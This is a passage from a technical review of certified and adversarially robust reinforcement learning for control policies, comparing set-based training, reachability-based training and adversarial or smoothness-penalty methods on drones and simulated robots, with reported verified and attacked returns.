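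The critic's penalty partly suppresses true differences in value, because the critic's input set pairs each possible reading with the action for that reading, as if the reading were the true state. Predicted returns vary over such a set even when the policy ignores its sensor, since a drone 1.1 m from its target has a lower expected return than one 0.9 m away. The results for the critic's weight $\eta_Q$ are consistent with this suppression. At $\eta_Q = 1$ the critic became too flat, training had trouble converging, and the verified return fell at small errors. A value of 0.01 gave the best verified returns at every radius, and lower values made them worse again.

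On the one-dimensional drone, SA-PC produced the more cautious policy. It had the highest verified return at large errors but a lower one at small errors. Wendl and colleagues could recover the return at small errors and keep much of the robustness at large ones by adjusting $\omega$.

SA-SC is also much slower to train. A zonotope with $q$ generators takes roughly $q + 1$ times as much arithmetic as a single input. In a network with two inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, up to 98 generators reach the last layer, though a graphics processor handles most of them in parallel. On the drone, the pendulum and the navigation task, SA-PC took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary training, and SA-SC took 4.2 to 5.3 times as long, partly because it has to store whole action sets in the buffer.

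The overhead was larger on Hopper, the one-legged robot. Ten episodes took 44.70 seconds with ordinary training, 134.07 with training against the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, and 343.56 with SA-PC. SA-PC thus took nearly eight times as long as ordinary training, although Wendl and colleagues describe the increase as moderate.

### Verified returns

The main experiments cover four tasks small enough for reachability analysis. The first uses the drone that moves up and down, and the second uses a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. In the third, the controller must balance a pendulum upright. The fourth is the navigation task, in which a vehicle starts at (3, 3) and must reach the origin without entering a square obstacle. Wendl and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and used the same penalty weights in every task.

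The experiments compared set-based training with ordinary DDPG and three kinds of adversarial training. Two of these, Naive and Grad, use the critic to find harmful readings, and the third uses the MAD attack. Another baseline, RORL, comes from research on learning from stored data and smooths the policy with adversarial examples.

The set-trained policies had higher verified returns than all of these as the errors grew, and the verifier could handle perturbation radii up to nine times larger. On the simple drone, the proofs extended beyond the radius used in training. At a radius of 0.15, the enclosure of the drone's heights and speeds stayed small enough to prove that the SA-PC policy was stable. The results were similar when Wendl and colleagues replaced DDPG with TD3, a later algorithm that trains two critics.

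Adversarial training, by contrast, did not improve the verified return in any of the tasks. But none of these baselines trained on enclosures, so the comparison does not show whether sets simpler than zonotopes would have done nearly as well. The image experiments of Koller and colleagues offer some evidence. On handwritten digits, replacing zonotopes with intervals in their method lowered standard accuracy from 98.60 to 97.77 per cent and verified accuracy from 96.13 to 95.35 per cent. In that experiment, most of the benefit came from training on some enclosure, and using zonotopes rather than intervals added less than a percentage point to each accuracy.

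The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where set-based training reached a standard accuracy of 63.87 per cent and a verified accuracy of 37.79 per cent, compared with 46.54 and 36.83 per cent for interval training. But Kaulen and colleagues got much higher scores from interval training at the same radius with careful tuning and a slower verifier, though on a different network. Much of the apparent advantage of zonotopes on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from comparing them with badly tuned interval training. On a dataset with 200 classes, the fast verifier could verify only 0.02 per cent of images for the set-trained networks, compared with 2.89 per cent for the interval-trained ones.

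### A steadier policy or an easier proof?

Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different enclosures. Consider

$$f_1(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad f_2(x) = \text{ReLU}(x + 10) - 10$$

Both networks return $x$ for any $x$ between −1 and 1. In the first network, both neurons can switch on or off, and each adds an error of 0.25, so the enclosure runs from −1.5 to 1.5. In the second, the neuron's input is always positive, so the enclosure is exactly −1 to 1. A stack of five networks like the first still returns $x$, but its enclosure is 7.6 times too wide. If this stack and a stack of five networks like the second were used as controllers, they would behave identically under every attack, but only the second stack would have a good verified return.

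Set-based training penalises large enclosures, so it can reduce the penalty by making the policy less sensitive or by making the network easier to verify. Easier verification is useful because a policy that nobody can verify may be unusable in an aircraft, but it does not make the policy itself safer.

On the navigation task, the set-trained controller was easier to verify than the ordinary one. CORA, the reachability program that Wendl and colleagues used, took 423.45 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 1.99 seconds to verify the set-trained one. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition between verification programs, gives similar times of 411.6 and 2.3 seconds for the same kind of task. CORA proved both controllers safe, but it had to split the problem repeatedly into smaller pieces for the ordinary one. Another program,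 CROWN-Reach, divided the set of starting positions into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the set-trained one. A third, JuliaReach, could verify only the set-trained controller.

On this specification, the ordinary controller was just as safe, and the 200-fold difference in time reflects only how hard the proof was. The competition's vehicle starts up to 0.1 m from the expected position in each direction, but its measurements are exact from then on, so the competition does not test robustness to a faulty sensor. When Wendl and colleagues added small errors to the measurements, an ordinary controller steered into the obstacle. Loose enclosures can't explain that failure, because a trajectory that hits the obstacle is a real counterexample.

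The image classifiers also show that a network can be robust to attack but hard to verify. On handwritten digits at radius 0.1, the TRADES networks trained by Koller and colleagues had the highest accuracy under attack, 98.40 per cent, but the fast verifier could not certify any images for them. The set-trained networks had an accuracy of 97.52 per cent under attack and a verified accuracy of 95.89 per cent. The enclosures of the TRADES outputs were on average about 150 times as large as those of the set-trained networks. Poor verified results therefore do not show that a network is fragile, and this also applies to adversarially trained controllers with poor verified returns.

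Koller and colleagues also varied the weight $\tau$ of the size penalty on the digits, from no penalty upward:

| Penalty weight $\tau$ | Standard accuracy (%) | Under attack (%) | Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.87 | 96.48 | 89.40 |
| 0.01 | 98.74 | 96.77 | 93.45 |
| 0.1 | 97.57 | 95.60 | 94.03 |
| 0.2 | 97.17 | 95.07 | 93.70 |
| 0.3 | 96.59 | 93.46 | 88.91 |

In the first row, the network trains on the centre of the enclosure with no penalty on size, and surprisingly, that alone made nearly 90 per cent of the images verifiable. A likely reason is that every neuron that can switch shifts the centre by its offset $t$, so very loose enclosures would also have badly misplaced centres, which training corrects.

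Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 0.1 increased verified accuracy by 4.6 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.9. The attack may have missed some harmful images at $\tau = 0$, so the true robust accuracy could have risen or fallen. Still, the simplest explanation is that the penalty made the networks easier to verify but slightly worse. At $\tau = 0.3$, all three measures were lower than with no penalty.

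A set-trained controller is more robust than an ordinary one if its verified return is higher than the ordinary controller's attacked return, however loose the enclosures are. Wendl and colleagues plot both returns for the simple drone and the pendulum, but they discuss them separately and do not make this comparison.

The best evidence that SA-PC produces a steadier policy comes from Hopper, where the measurement does not involve an enclosure. SA-PC had a better worst-case return than the baselines both over 200 runs with random noise and over 50 runs under the MAD attack. The MAD result is partly expected, because SA-PC trains the policy to limit the same change in action that this attack maximises. An attack that found small but badly timed changes might do more damage. Random noise is not connected to the training loss in this way, but it is a much weaker test.

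Set-based training probably makes the policy steadier and the enclosures tighter. The collisions in the navigation task and the Hopper results are hard to explain without a steadier policy. The factor of nine, however, measures how far the proofs extend, and a modest improvement in tightness can extend them a long way because the excess in an enclosure carries over from one time step to the next.

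### The loss when measurements are exact

On the simple drone, a larger $\eta_\mu$ slightly lowered the verified return near zero error and raised it at large errors. At zero error and from a known starting point, the enclosure has almost no width, so the verified return is practically the nominal return. Wendl and colleagues judged 0.1 a good compromise. A small penalty may lower the nominal return so little because, as in the linear plant, the control cost is almost flat near the best gain.

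The SA-PC drone loses reward mainly on the way to its target. It flies at lower vertical speeds and arrives later than the other drones. When errors are zero or small, its return can fall below that of the ordinary policy. The fastest flight would use full thrust in one direction and then in the other. Near the switch, a small error in the reading can change the action from one extreme to the other, so the action set covers almost the whole range from −1 to 1. A policy with small action sets has to switch gradually, which probably means braking earlier and more gently.

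A rough calculation shows how much this can slow the drone. If it can accelerate and brake at about 10 m/s², it could cover 4 m in 1.3 seconds, with a top speed of 6.3 m/s. If it never exceeded half that speed, the trip would take 1.6 seconds, and its total penalty would be about 25 per cent higher even if it hovered just as well at the end. The extra third of a second would not matter for a drone that inspects a bridge, but it may matter for one that has to avoid another aircraft.

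The classifiers also lost accuracy as the penalty grew, about 1.3 points between $\tau = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$ in the table above. The drop in accuracy was much larger on harder images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the set-trained networks' standard accuracy was 19 points below that of TRADES, which itself gives up some accuracy for robustness.

Hopper looks like an exception. Even without noise, the worst returns of the SA-PC policies over randomly chosen starts were consistently higher than those of policies trained on individual harmful inputs. This result covers only the worst runs, not the average, and compares SA-PC only with other robust methods. The noise-free learning curves were similar to those of ordinary DDPG, so SA-PC seems to have lowered noise-free returns on Hopper only slightly, with no sign of a gain. A low return on Hopper usually means that the robot fell early, and a policy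 that reacts less abruptly to the robot's state may lead to fewer falls even when the sensors are perfect.

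## What changes when training constrains the reachable set over many steps?

Set-based training keeps the action set small, but that does not guarantee a small reachable set. Several research groups therefore train on the reachable set. At each update, they compute where the system could go over the next several steps and adjust the policy's weights accordingly. This is closer to what a designer wants, but it requires a model of the physics, and the computed enclosures of the reachable set get looser with every step.

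### Rolling a set forward

The program starts from a box of possible states and adds the sensor error to get a box of possible readings. It passes the readings through the policy to enclose the actions, then passes the states and actions through the dynamics to enclose the next states. After repeating this for $T$ steps, it computes a loss from the enclosures. It then backpropagates that loss through all $T$ copies of the policy and the dynamics.

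Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, illustrate this with a two-step example. The next state is the state plus the action, plus noise that averages zero. The reward is also the state plus the action, and the policy simply outputs its reading. The state starts at 1 and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5. On average over the noise, the ranges are:

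| Step | State | Reading | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The total reward is 6 with exact readings and between 4 and 8 with sensor errors, so the verified return is 4. The range of rewards is wider at the second step because the first sensor error has already moved the state.

Training that constrains the reachable set needs the system's dynamics as equations or as a neural network. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use a black-box simulator, which takes one state and one action and returns one next state. Such a simulator can't take a set of states as input, and running it on many sampled states may miss the worst states the system can reach. Any resulting proof about the reachable set covers the model of the dynamics rather than the real machine.

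### Why the enclosures grow

Separate intervals give the exact answer in that example because the policy pushes the state further in the direction it is already going. When a stabilising policy pushes the state back, they give bounds that are far too wide. For example, the stable linear plant with $a = 0.8$ and a gain of 0.46 might start within 0.1 of its target, with exact measurements and no noise. Each step multiplies the true deviation by $0.8 - 0.46 = 0.34$, so after ten steps the state is within about two millionths of the target. A program that stores the state and the action as separate intervals does not record that the action opposes the state. It has to allow for the highest state together with the action meant for the lowest one, so each step multiplies the interval's width by $0.8 + 0.46 = 1.26$. After ten steps, its enclosure runs from −1 to 1.

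The looseness also gives training the wrong gradient. The factor $a + k$ is smallest when the gain $k$ is zero, so penalizing the width of these intervals pushes the policy toward not using its sensor. This happens even in the unstable plant, where the state grows without bound if the gain is zero.

Linear bounds such as CROWN's avoid this within a single step because they keep track of the fact that both terms depend on the same $x$. But many programs enclose the set in a new box after each step, which causes a similar problem. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square set by 45 degrees per step, roughly as an oscillating drone's height and speed do. The set keeps its size, but each new upright box is 1.41 times as wide as the last, so after ten steps the box is 32 times too wide.

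Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, reduce this growth with Taylor models. A Taylor model encloses a set with a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. The simplest version they use is $c + Az + I$, where $z$ contains the starting state and the time, $A$ describes how the current state depends on them, and $I$ is the error interval. They bound the policy with CROWN, but force CROWN's upper and lower lines to have the same slope, so that the result is still a Taylor model and the dependence is kept from one step to the next. In their tests on a four-rotor drone, an interval-based program was slightly faster but returned infinitely large sets in up to 95 per cent of trials.

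### A safe region or a small set

A loss on the reachable set can do two quite different jobs. It can keep the set inside a safe region, or it can make the set small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = \sum_t \max(0,\ \text{distance by which } \mathcal{S}_t \text{ leaves the safe region}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} = \sum_t \text{width}(\mathcal{S}_t)$$

where $\mathcal{S}_t$ is the enclosure at step $t$. The safety loss is exactly zero, with a gradient of zero, once every enclosure fits inside the region. From then on the policy is free to pursue reward. The size loss keeps pulling on the weights however far the system is from danger.

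In the stable plant, the gain with the lowest nominal cost is 0.46. At that gain, sensor errors of up to $\epsilon$ can push the state 0.70 $\epsilon$ from its target (leaving out process noise, as before). If the safe region extends $\epsilon$ on either side of the target, this gain already satisfies the constraint and the nominal cost does not rise. If the region extends only 0.6 $\epsilon$, the gain has to fall to 0.30, which raises the nominal cost by 6 per cent. At 0.5 $\epsilon$, the gain is 0.20 and the increase is 19 per cent. A penalty on the size of the reachable set lowers the gain in all three cases, because it does not depend on where the safe region ends. For example, adding half the set's radius (in units of $\epsilon$) to the cost lowers the gain to about 0.42 and raises the nominal cost by about 0.4 per cent.

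A loose enclosure can make a safety constraint reduce performance even when the policy trained without it already satisfies it. If the program's enclosure is twice as wide as the true reachable set, a safe region of $\epsilon$ is as restrictive as one of 0.5 $\epsilon$ would be with exact sets. Performance then falls by 19 per cent.

The source of the uncertainty also matters. Of the four methods below, only that of Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri allows a sensor error at every step. The other three start from an uncertain state but then give the policy exact measurements. In the stable plant, a deviation at the start shrinks by a factor of $|0.8 - k|$ per step, so a gain of 0.8 shrinks the reachable set fastest. With sensor errors, a gain of zero gives the smallest set. Penalising the size of the set therefore pushes the gain towards 0.8 in the first case and towards zero in the second. Raising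 the gain to 0.8 would increase the nominal cost by 20 per cent and, with sensor errors, increase the reachable radius from 0.70 $\epsilon$ to 0.80 $\epsilon$. A small reachable set from an uncertain start is therefore no evidence that a policy tolerates sensor errors.

### Proofs over a growing horizon

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) introduce VSRL, a method that maximises reward subject to a proof that the system stays in a safe region for the first $K$ steps. They approximate the physics with small ReLU networks, so one verifier can handle the policy and the dynamics together. The training loss combines an ordinary safe reinforcement learning loss with a bound loss that is zero once the enclosures of the reachable sets lie inside the safe region.

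Training starts with a short horizon and lengthens it in stages. Each stage adds several steps, because a policy that is safe for ten steps may be flying too fast to avoid an obstacle on the eleventh. The program also stores the starting regions that failed or nearly failed at earlier stages and keeps training on them. To save memory, it treats the enclosure from an earlier step as fixed and computes gradients through only the last few steps. On a drone with 12 state variables, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training at a horizon of eight steps from 404 to 50 seconds.

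A single controller was not enough for the four harder tasks, where it was provably safe from 99.0, 97.6, 96.9 and 74.7 per cent of the starting regions. The program groups the remaining regions by the kind of violation, such as a collision with a particular obstacle, and fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every region has a provably safe controller. The starting state then determines which controller runs. Two to four controllers were enough for the middle three tasks, and all five tasks reached 100 per cent.

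Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with other safe reinforcement learning methods, which limit violations during training but don't aim for a proof:

| Task | Steps proved safe, VSRL | Steps proved safe, best baseline | Reward, VSRL | Reward, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
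| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The baseline with the best proof length is often not the one with the best reward. All the baselines are constrained, so the table doesn't show how much reward is lost to safety overall. It shows the additional loss from requiring a proof, which is little or nothing in the middle three tasks. The 2D drone takes a step every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps is one second of flight. VSRL had no violations in full episodes of 500 steps, starting from ten million sampled states, but this was tested rather than proved.

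Wu and colleagues consider lane following the only task with a significant loss of reward. The 3D drone's reward is also 16 per cent below the best baseline's, and that gap is probably real, given standard deviations of 14 and 12 over ten episodes. But that baseline was safe from only 88 per cent of the sampled starts, so some of its lead may come from flying closer to the obstacles.

The 44 per cent loss in lane following is harder to justify. All the baselines there stayed safe for the whole episode from 99.9 per cent of the sampled starts, so staying in the lane can hardly have required giving up so much reward. The proof is a more likely cause, because for 80 steps the enclosure, including its excess, had to fit inside the lane and within the limits on angle and speed, as in the example of an enclosure twice too wide. Training could also have got stuck at a poor policy. Wu and colleagues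 did not test either explanation.

### Penalising the size of the set

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, dropped the reward. Their loss depends only on the enclosures, which CROWN recomputes at each step. One term pulls the centre of each enclosure toward the goal, others penalise overlap with obstacles, and another penalises the enclosures' volume. They trained controllers for a simple vehicle steered by speed and turning rate, over 24 steps, and for a drone with six state variables, over 20 steps. In both cases the enclosures reached the goal region and avoided every obstacle.

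A further loss term, which penalises changes between successive enclosures late in the run, can extend the proof beyond the finite horizon. With this term, one vehicle's enclosure at step 23 lay entirely inside its enclosure at step 22. Any state in the earlier set therefore leads back into that set, so the vehicle can never leave it. However, the set was 5.5 units long and the goal region only 1 unit wide, so this proves that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stays within it.

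Chaudhury and colleagues trained the vehicle twice, with a weight of 4 on the volume term and then 0.05. In that task, the heavier penalty made the enclosures much tighter and the policy easier to verify, but the sampled trajectories were almost identical. This suggests that a size penalty may reduce reward only slightly, because it may change little about how the vehicle drives. They did not measure reward or train an unconstrained policy for comparison, and each proof covers one starting box, so the experiments give neither the loss in nominal performance nor a verified fraction.

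Shen and Chou do have an unpenalised baseline, the same network trained without the size term. Their penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reach}} = \log(1 + V)$$

averaged over the training episodes, where $V$ is the sum of the enclosure's widths over all steps and state variables. Unlike the logarithm in set-based training, this one stops at zero, so a policy can't earn an unlimited bonus by shrinking the set. As in VSRL, the horizon grows during training, while the starting uncertainty shrinks to its final value. Their controllers learn by imitating an existing controller, not by reinforcement learning, so nominal performance here means tracking error.

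Shen and Chou tested the penalty on a drone and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, with 1,000 random starting sets. It made the enclosures much smaller with what they call "only slight degradation" in nominal performance, which they show in plots without giving a percentage. The imitation loss probably keeps the degradation small, because it holds the policy close to a controller that already works. They also used the trained networks in a planner that chooses actions by looking ahead. All versions succeeded about equally often with little or no disturbance, but the planner with reachable sets and penalised networks did best under large disturbances.

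Long horizons remained a problem even after this training. At the original horizon, the enclosures for the drone's controller had 1.9 times the volume of the set that dense sampling found. At five times that horizon, the ratio was 18.6, and 42 per cent of the runs ended with an infinite enclosure. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces by the drone's angles lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24 per cent. The ratios are medians over the finite runs only, so they understate the problem.

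### Bounding the reward that an attack can take

CAROL, the method of Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, is the closest of the four to the robust objective for a drone with a noisy sensor. It learns a neural model of the environment while it learns the policy, and uses interval bounds on both to find a lower bound $R_{\min}$ on the return under sensor errors. Training then maximises the nominal return subject to

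$$R_{\text{nominal}} - R_{\min} \le \Delta$$

A multiplier on the constraint rises while the gap exceeds $\Delta$ and otherwise falls until it reaches zero. As with a safe region, the constraint does not restrict the policy once it is slack. A wide reachable set is acceptable if every state in it earns nearly the same reward.

CAROL allows any horizon, but Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri set it to one step in every training run. The policy therefore trained on the reward that sensor errors could remove in a single step, and they used longer sequences only to certify the finished policy. So CAROL's results provide little evidence about training on long horizons, although they include a proper unconstrained baseline, MBPO, which is the algorithm CAROL builds on. The table uses the maximal action difference attack, at radius 0.075 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 for the other two.

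| Robot | Nominal, MBPO | Nominal, CAROL | Attacked, MBPO | Attacked, CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3246 | 3290 | 2874 | 3201 |
| Walker2d | 3816 | 3784 | 3617 | 3774 |
| Ant | 4052 | 5697 | 406 | 5362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7706 | 5822 | 2315 | 3962 |

Robust training did not measurably reduce nominal return on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, nominal return fell by 24 per cent, with a very large spread between episodes. On Ant it rose by 41 per cent, mostly because the MBPO baseline was weak. Another robust method reached 5369 on the same robot, so MBPO was far below the best possible nominal return, and we can't use it to measure how much return a well-trained policy would lose by being made robust.

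The certificates are much weaker than the attacked returns suggest. They use a perturbation radius of 1/255, or about 0.004, which is 13 to 19 times smaller than the radius in training. Episodes last 1,000 steps, but the bound was already poor at 10 steps for Ant and at 20 for HalfCheetah. The learned model adds its own uncertainty. If its error stays within the measured limit with probability $1 - \delta_E$ at each step, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

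$$\text{worst-case return} \;\ge\; \hat R - \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}}{\delta N}} - \big(1 - (1-\delta_E)^T\big)\,C$$

where $\hat R$ is the average computed bound over $N$ sampled runs, Var is the variance of that bound, and $C$ limits the damage when the model is wrong. In the experiments $1 - \delta_E$ was 0.9. The chance that the enclosure contains the true trajectory is then guaranteed to be only 35 per cent after 10 steps and 12 per cent after 20. The published certified scores are values of $\hat R$, before either correction.

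### Certified control with no loss of reward

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022) report in *Trainify* that their certified controllers earned as much reward as conventionally trained ones. Their method divides the state space into boxes and trains a policy whose only input is the box containing the current state, so it takes the same action throughout each box. A program then checks every possible sequence of boxes against the safety requirements. If the program finds a violation, the method splits the boxes involved and trains the policy again. Because the number of boxes is finite, the check can cover an unlimited number of steps.

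The baseline is appropriate because conventional training has no safety constraint. The result is also theoretically plausible. In the stable linear plant, acting on the centre of a box instead of the exact state is like adding a small sensor error. Boxes half as wide as the standard deviation of the process noise would raise the nominal cost by less than 1 per cent.

The tasks are less convincing. They are six classic control systems, which tend to be easy for any competent policy. In the usual version of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the controller earns one point per step until the pole falls or the episode ends. Many different policies get the maximum score, so a tie can't show whether certification made the controller worse. The safety requirement, that the pole stays up, is also nearly the same as the goal, so safety and reward rarely conflict. Harder tasks would need far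 more boxes. With 100 intervals per variable, two state variables give 10,000 boxes and six give a trillion. Splitting boxes only where a check fails reduces these numbers, but a drone flying among obstacles would still need small boxes in many places.

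## What do adversarial training and smoothness penalties cost in reward?

Reachability programs can't yet track a walking robot's possible states for long, so most research on such robots uses training methods that need less computation and tests the resulting policies with attacks. In adversarial training, an attack alters the measurements while the policy learns. A smoothness penalty discourages the policy from changing its action when the measurements change slightly. In tests on the same few simulated robots, the effect of these methods on nominal return ranged from losing nearly all of it to more than doubling it, though the largest gains came where ordinary training had done badly.

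### Training under attack

Adversarial training came to reinforcement learning from image classification. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes two versions from 2017. Pattanaik and colleagues trained agents on observations altered to make the worst action more likely. Behzadan and Munir periodically added altered states to the stored experience a Q-network learns from, choosing the alterations that most increased its prediction error.

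In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method for these robots. PPO runs the current policy for a few thousand steps and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. The table gives nominal return, then the lowest return under five attacks.

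| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Half of training steps attacked | Penalty (random search) | Penalty (bounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3523 / 1403 | 3704 / 1224 |
| Walker2d | 4620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4912 / 2468 | 4487 / 2076 |
| Humanoid | 5271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6624 / 6074 | 6401 / 4690 |

Adversarial training ruined the agents. With every step attacked, the Humanoid's nominal return was 141.

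The attack used in training substituted the reading with the lowest predicted return. Zhang and colleagues themselves object that such a reading describes a bad state, which is different from triggering a bad action. But a mismatch between the training and test attacks can't explain the collapse. The Hopper agent that trained under attack at every step had not learned to hop, and it scored 4 points under an attack that also relies on predicted returns and 6 with exact measurements.

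A likely reason is that false readings worsen the data the agent collects as well as what it learns from that data. A robot that acts on a false reading falls over, so it learns mostly from short episodes that end in a fall, whereas an attacked photograph still has the right label. The problem is milder in games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Behzadan and Munir's method lowered the score without an attack from 21 to 10.1, and the agent still lost every point under attack.

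### A penalty on how far the action moves

Zhang and colleagues' alternative trains on exact measurements. A PPO policy outputs an average action $\mu(s)$ and adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, so that it tries slightly different actions. Their method, SA-PPO, adds a weighted robustness penalty to the PPO loss:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

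For each state in the batch, the penalty uses the reading in the box that moves the average action furthest relative to the noise. This equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the action distributions for the state and for that reading. The SA-MDP bound on the loss under attack justifies the penalty.

Sensor errors could shift the hand-written drone policy's action by at most 0.08. If the policy added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the penalty would be $\frac{1}{2}(0.08/0.2)^2 = 0.08$ per state. Doubling the policy's sensitivity would quadruple the penalty.

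This penalty is safer than the logarithmic one in set-based training because it is quadratic. In the stable linear plant, it amounts to adding $\lambda k^2$ to the nominal cost. That term is flat at $k = 0$, where the nominal cost is still falling steeply, so no finite weight reduces the gain to zero. At $\lambda = 3$, the gain settles at 0.26 and the nominal cost rises by 10 per cent.

A gradient search for the maximum inside the penalty never moves if it starts at the true state, because the change in action is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) avoids this by adding random noise to each step, but it may miss the worst reading and so underestimate the penalty. The other option is to bound the network's output, as CROWN does, and penalise the upper bound, which may be too high. Bounds gave the highest nominal return on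 Hopper, but SGLD had the higher attacked return on all three robots.

For policies without noise, such as those trained by DDPG, the penalty is proportional to the largest change in the action itself.

### Gains and losses in the 2020 results

The penalty raised the Humanoid's nominal return by 26 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robust objective can help when the state has many dimensions, as the Humanoid's does with 376. They took PPO's settings from an earlier search but tried six weights for the penalty, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning. However, a later study, described below, got a similar result with 17 agents per method. The median PPO agent scored 5227 and the median SA-PPO agent scored 6315.

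Large gains with DDPG are less informative, because DDPG had been doing badly on these tasks and almost anything that steadied it would have helped. The penalty raised nominal return from 1487 to 2254 on Ant and from 1870 to as much as 4540 on Walker2d, but ordinary PPO agents earn over 4600 on both.

Where ordinary DDPG worked well, the penalty reduced reward only slightly. Hopper's nominal return fell by 5 to 7 per cent, from 3302 to 3128 with bounds and 3068 with SGLD. On Reacher, a robot arm that must touch a target, it fell from −4.37 to −5.24 and −5.38. Both losses are smaller than the standard deviation between episodes. Reacher's return under the strongest attack improved from −27.87 to about −12. The inverted pendulum showed no loss, but every method earned the maximum of 1000 with exact measurements, so the task was probably too easy to reveal one.

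### Later methods

A smoothness penalty treats all changes of action alike, but a robot's knee may tolerate a large error at one moment and almost none at the next. Later methods are designed to take this into account.

ATLA (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) alternates between training the policy and training an adversary, a second network that chooses the false readings. The adversary learns which errors do the most harm over a whole episode, but training it against the policy takes extra simulation.

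RADIAL, also from 2021, changes the PPO loss instead. It computes bounds on the probability of each action over the box of readings. To train the policy under a pessimistic assumption, it uses the lower bound if the action had a positive advantage and the upper bound otherwise.

WocaR, from 2022, estimates how bad things could get in the long run. It trains a second critic that assumes the adversary will pick the worst action from the action set $\mathcal{A}(s')$ at every later step:

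$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s',a')\Big]$$

The policy then favours actions that have a high value under both this critic and the ordinary one. Training doesn't require attacked episodes, because bounds on the network show which actions an adversary could trigger.

All of these methods have a weight that the designer must choose without knowing how much it will reduce the nominal return. With a lexicographic objective, the designer ranks the two aims instead, first finding the highest nominal return and then looking for the least sensitive policy whose nominal return is within a stated distance of it. In the stable linear plant, a designer who accepts a 5 per cent higher nominal cost would get a gain of 0.31 instead of 0.46, which cuts the action set by a third and the reachable radius from 0.70 $\epsilon$ to 0.61 $\epsilon$.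 For a neural policy, however, the highest nominal return is unknown, so the designer would have to use the return from ordinary training, which can be well below what a robust policy achieves, as it is on the Humanoid.

### Seventeen agents per method

The most careful comparison of these methods is *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025). They trained 17 agents per method on four robots and compared ordinary PPO with SA, RADIAL, WocaR, pure worst-case training and their own new method, BAR. They used six attacks. The first three are random noise, an attack based on a critic, and the maximal action difference (MAD) attack. The fourth, Robust Sarsa, trains a new critic for the finished policy and uses it to find false readings that lead to low-value actions, with a smoothness penalty so that the critic gives reliable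 directions. The fifth, SA-RL, trains a second policy to choose the false readings. The sixth, PA-AD, trains a second policy to choose the direction in which to push the victim's action, then uses a gradient step to find a reading that pushes it that way.

The table gives nominal return, then the lowest return under the six attacks. The perturbation radius, in normalised units, is 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two.

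| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
| Worst case only | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| SA | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 | 5367 / 2355 |
| RADIAL | 3254 / 993 | 2531 / 426 | 4739 / 1327 | 4358 / 2364 |
| WocaR | 3629 / 1171 | 4226 / 1064 | 4723 / 2270 | 4069 / 1830 |
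| BAR | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

Pure worst-case training reduced nominal return by 32 per cent on Hopper and 72 per cent on HalfCheetah, with reductions on the other two robots falling between these figures. The method looks much better when judged by relative loss under attack. On Ant it lost less than 4 per cent, the smallest loss in the table, but the BAR agent earned far more both with and without an attack.

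BAR's nominal return was 20 per cent above PPO's on Hopper and 1.5 per cent above on Walker2d, but 4 per cent below on HalfCheetah and 7 per cent below on Ant. SA, the 2020 penalty, also gained on Hopper and Walker2d, and lost 5 per cent on HalfCheetah and 0.3 per cent on Ant. So BAR preserved nominal return no better than SA, but its return under attack was more than twice SA's on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

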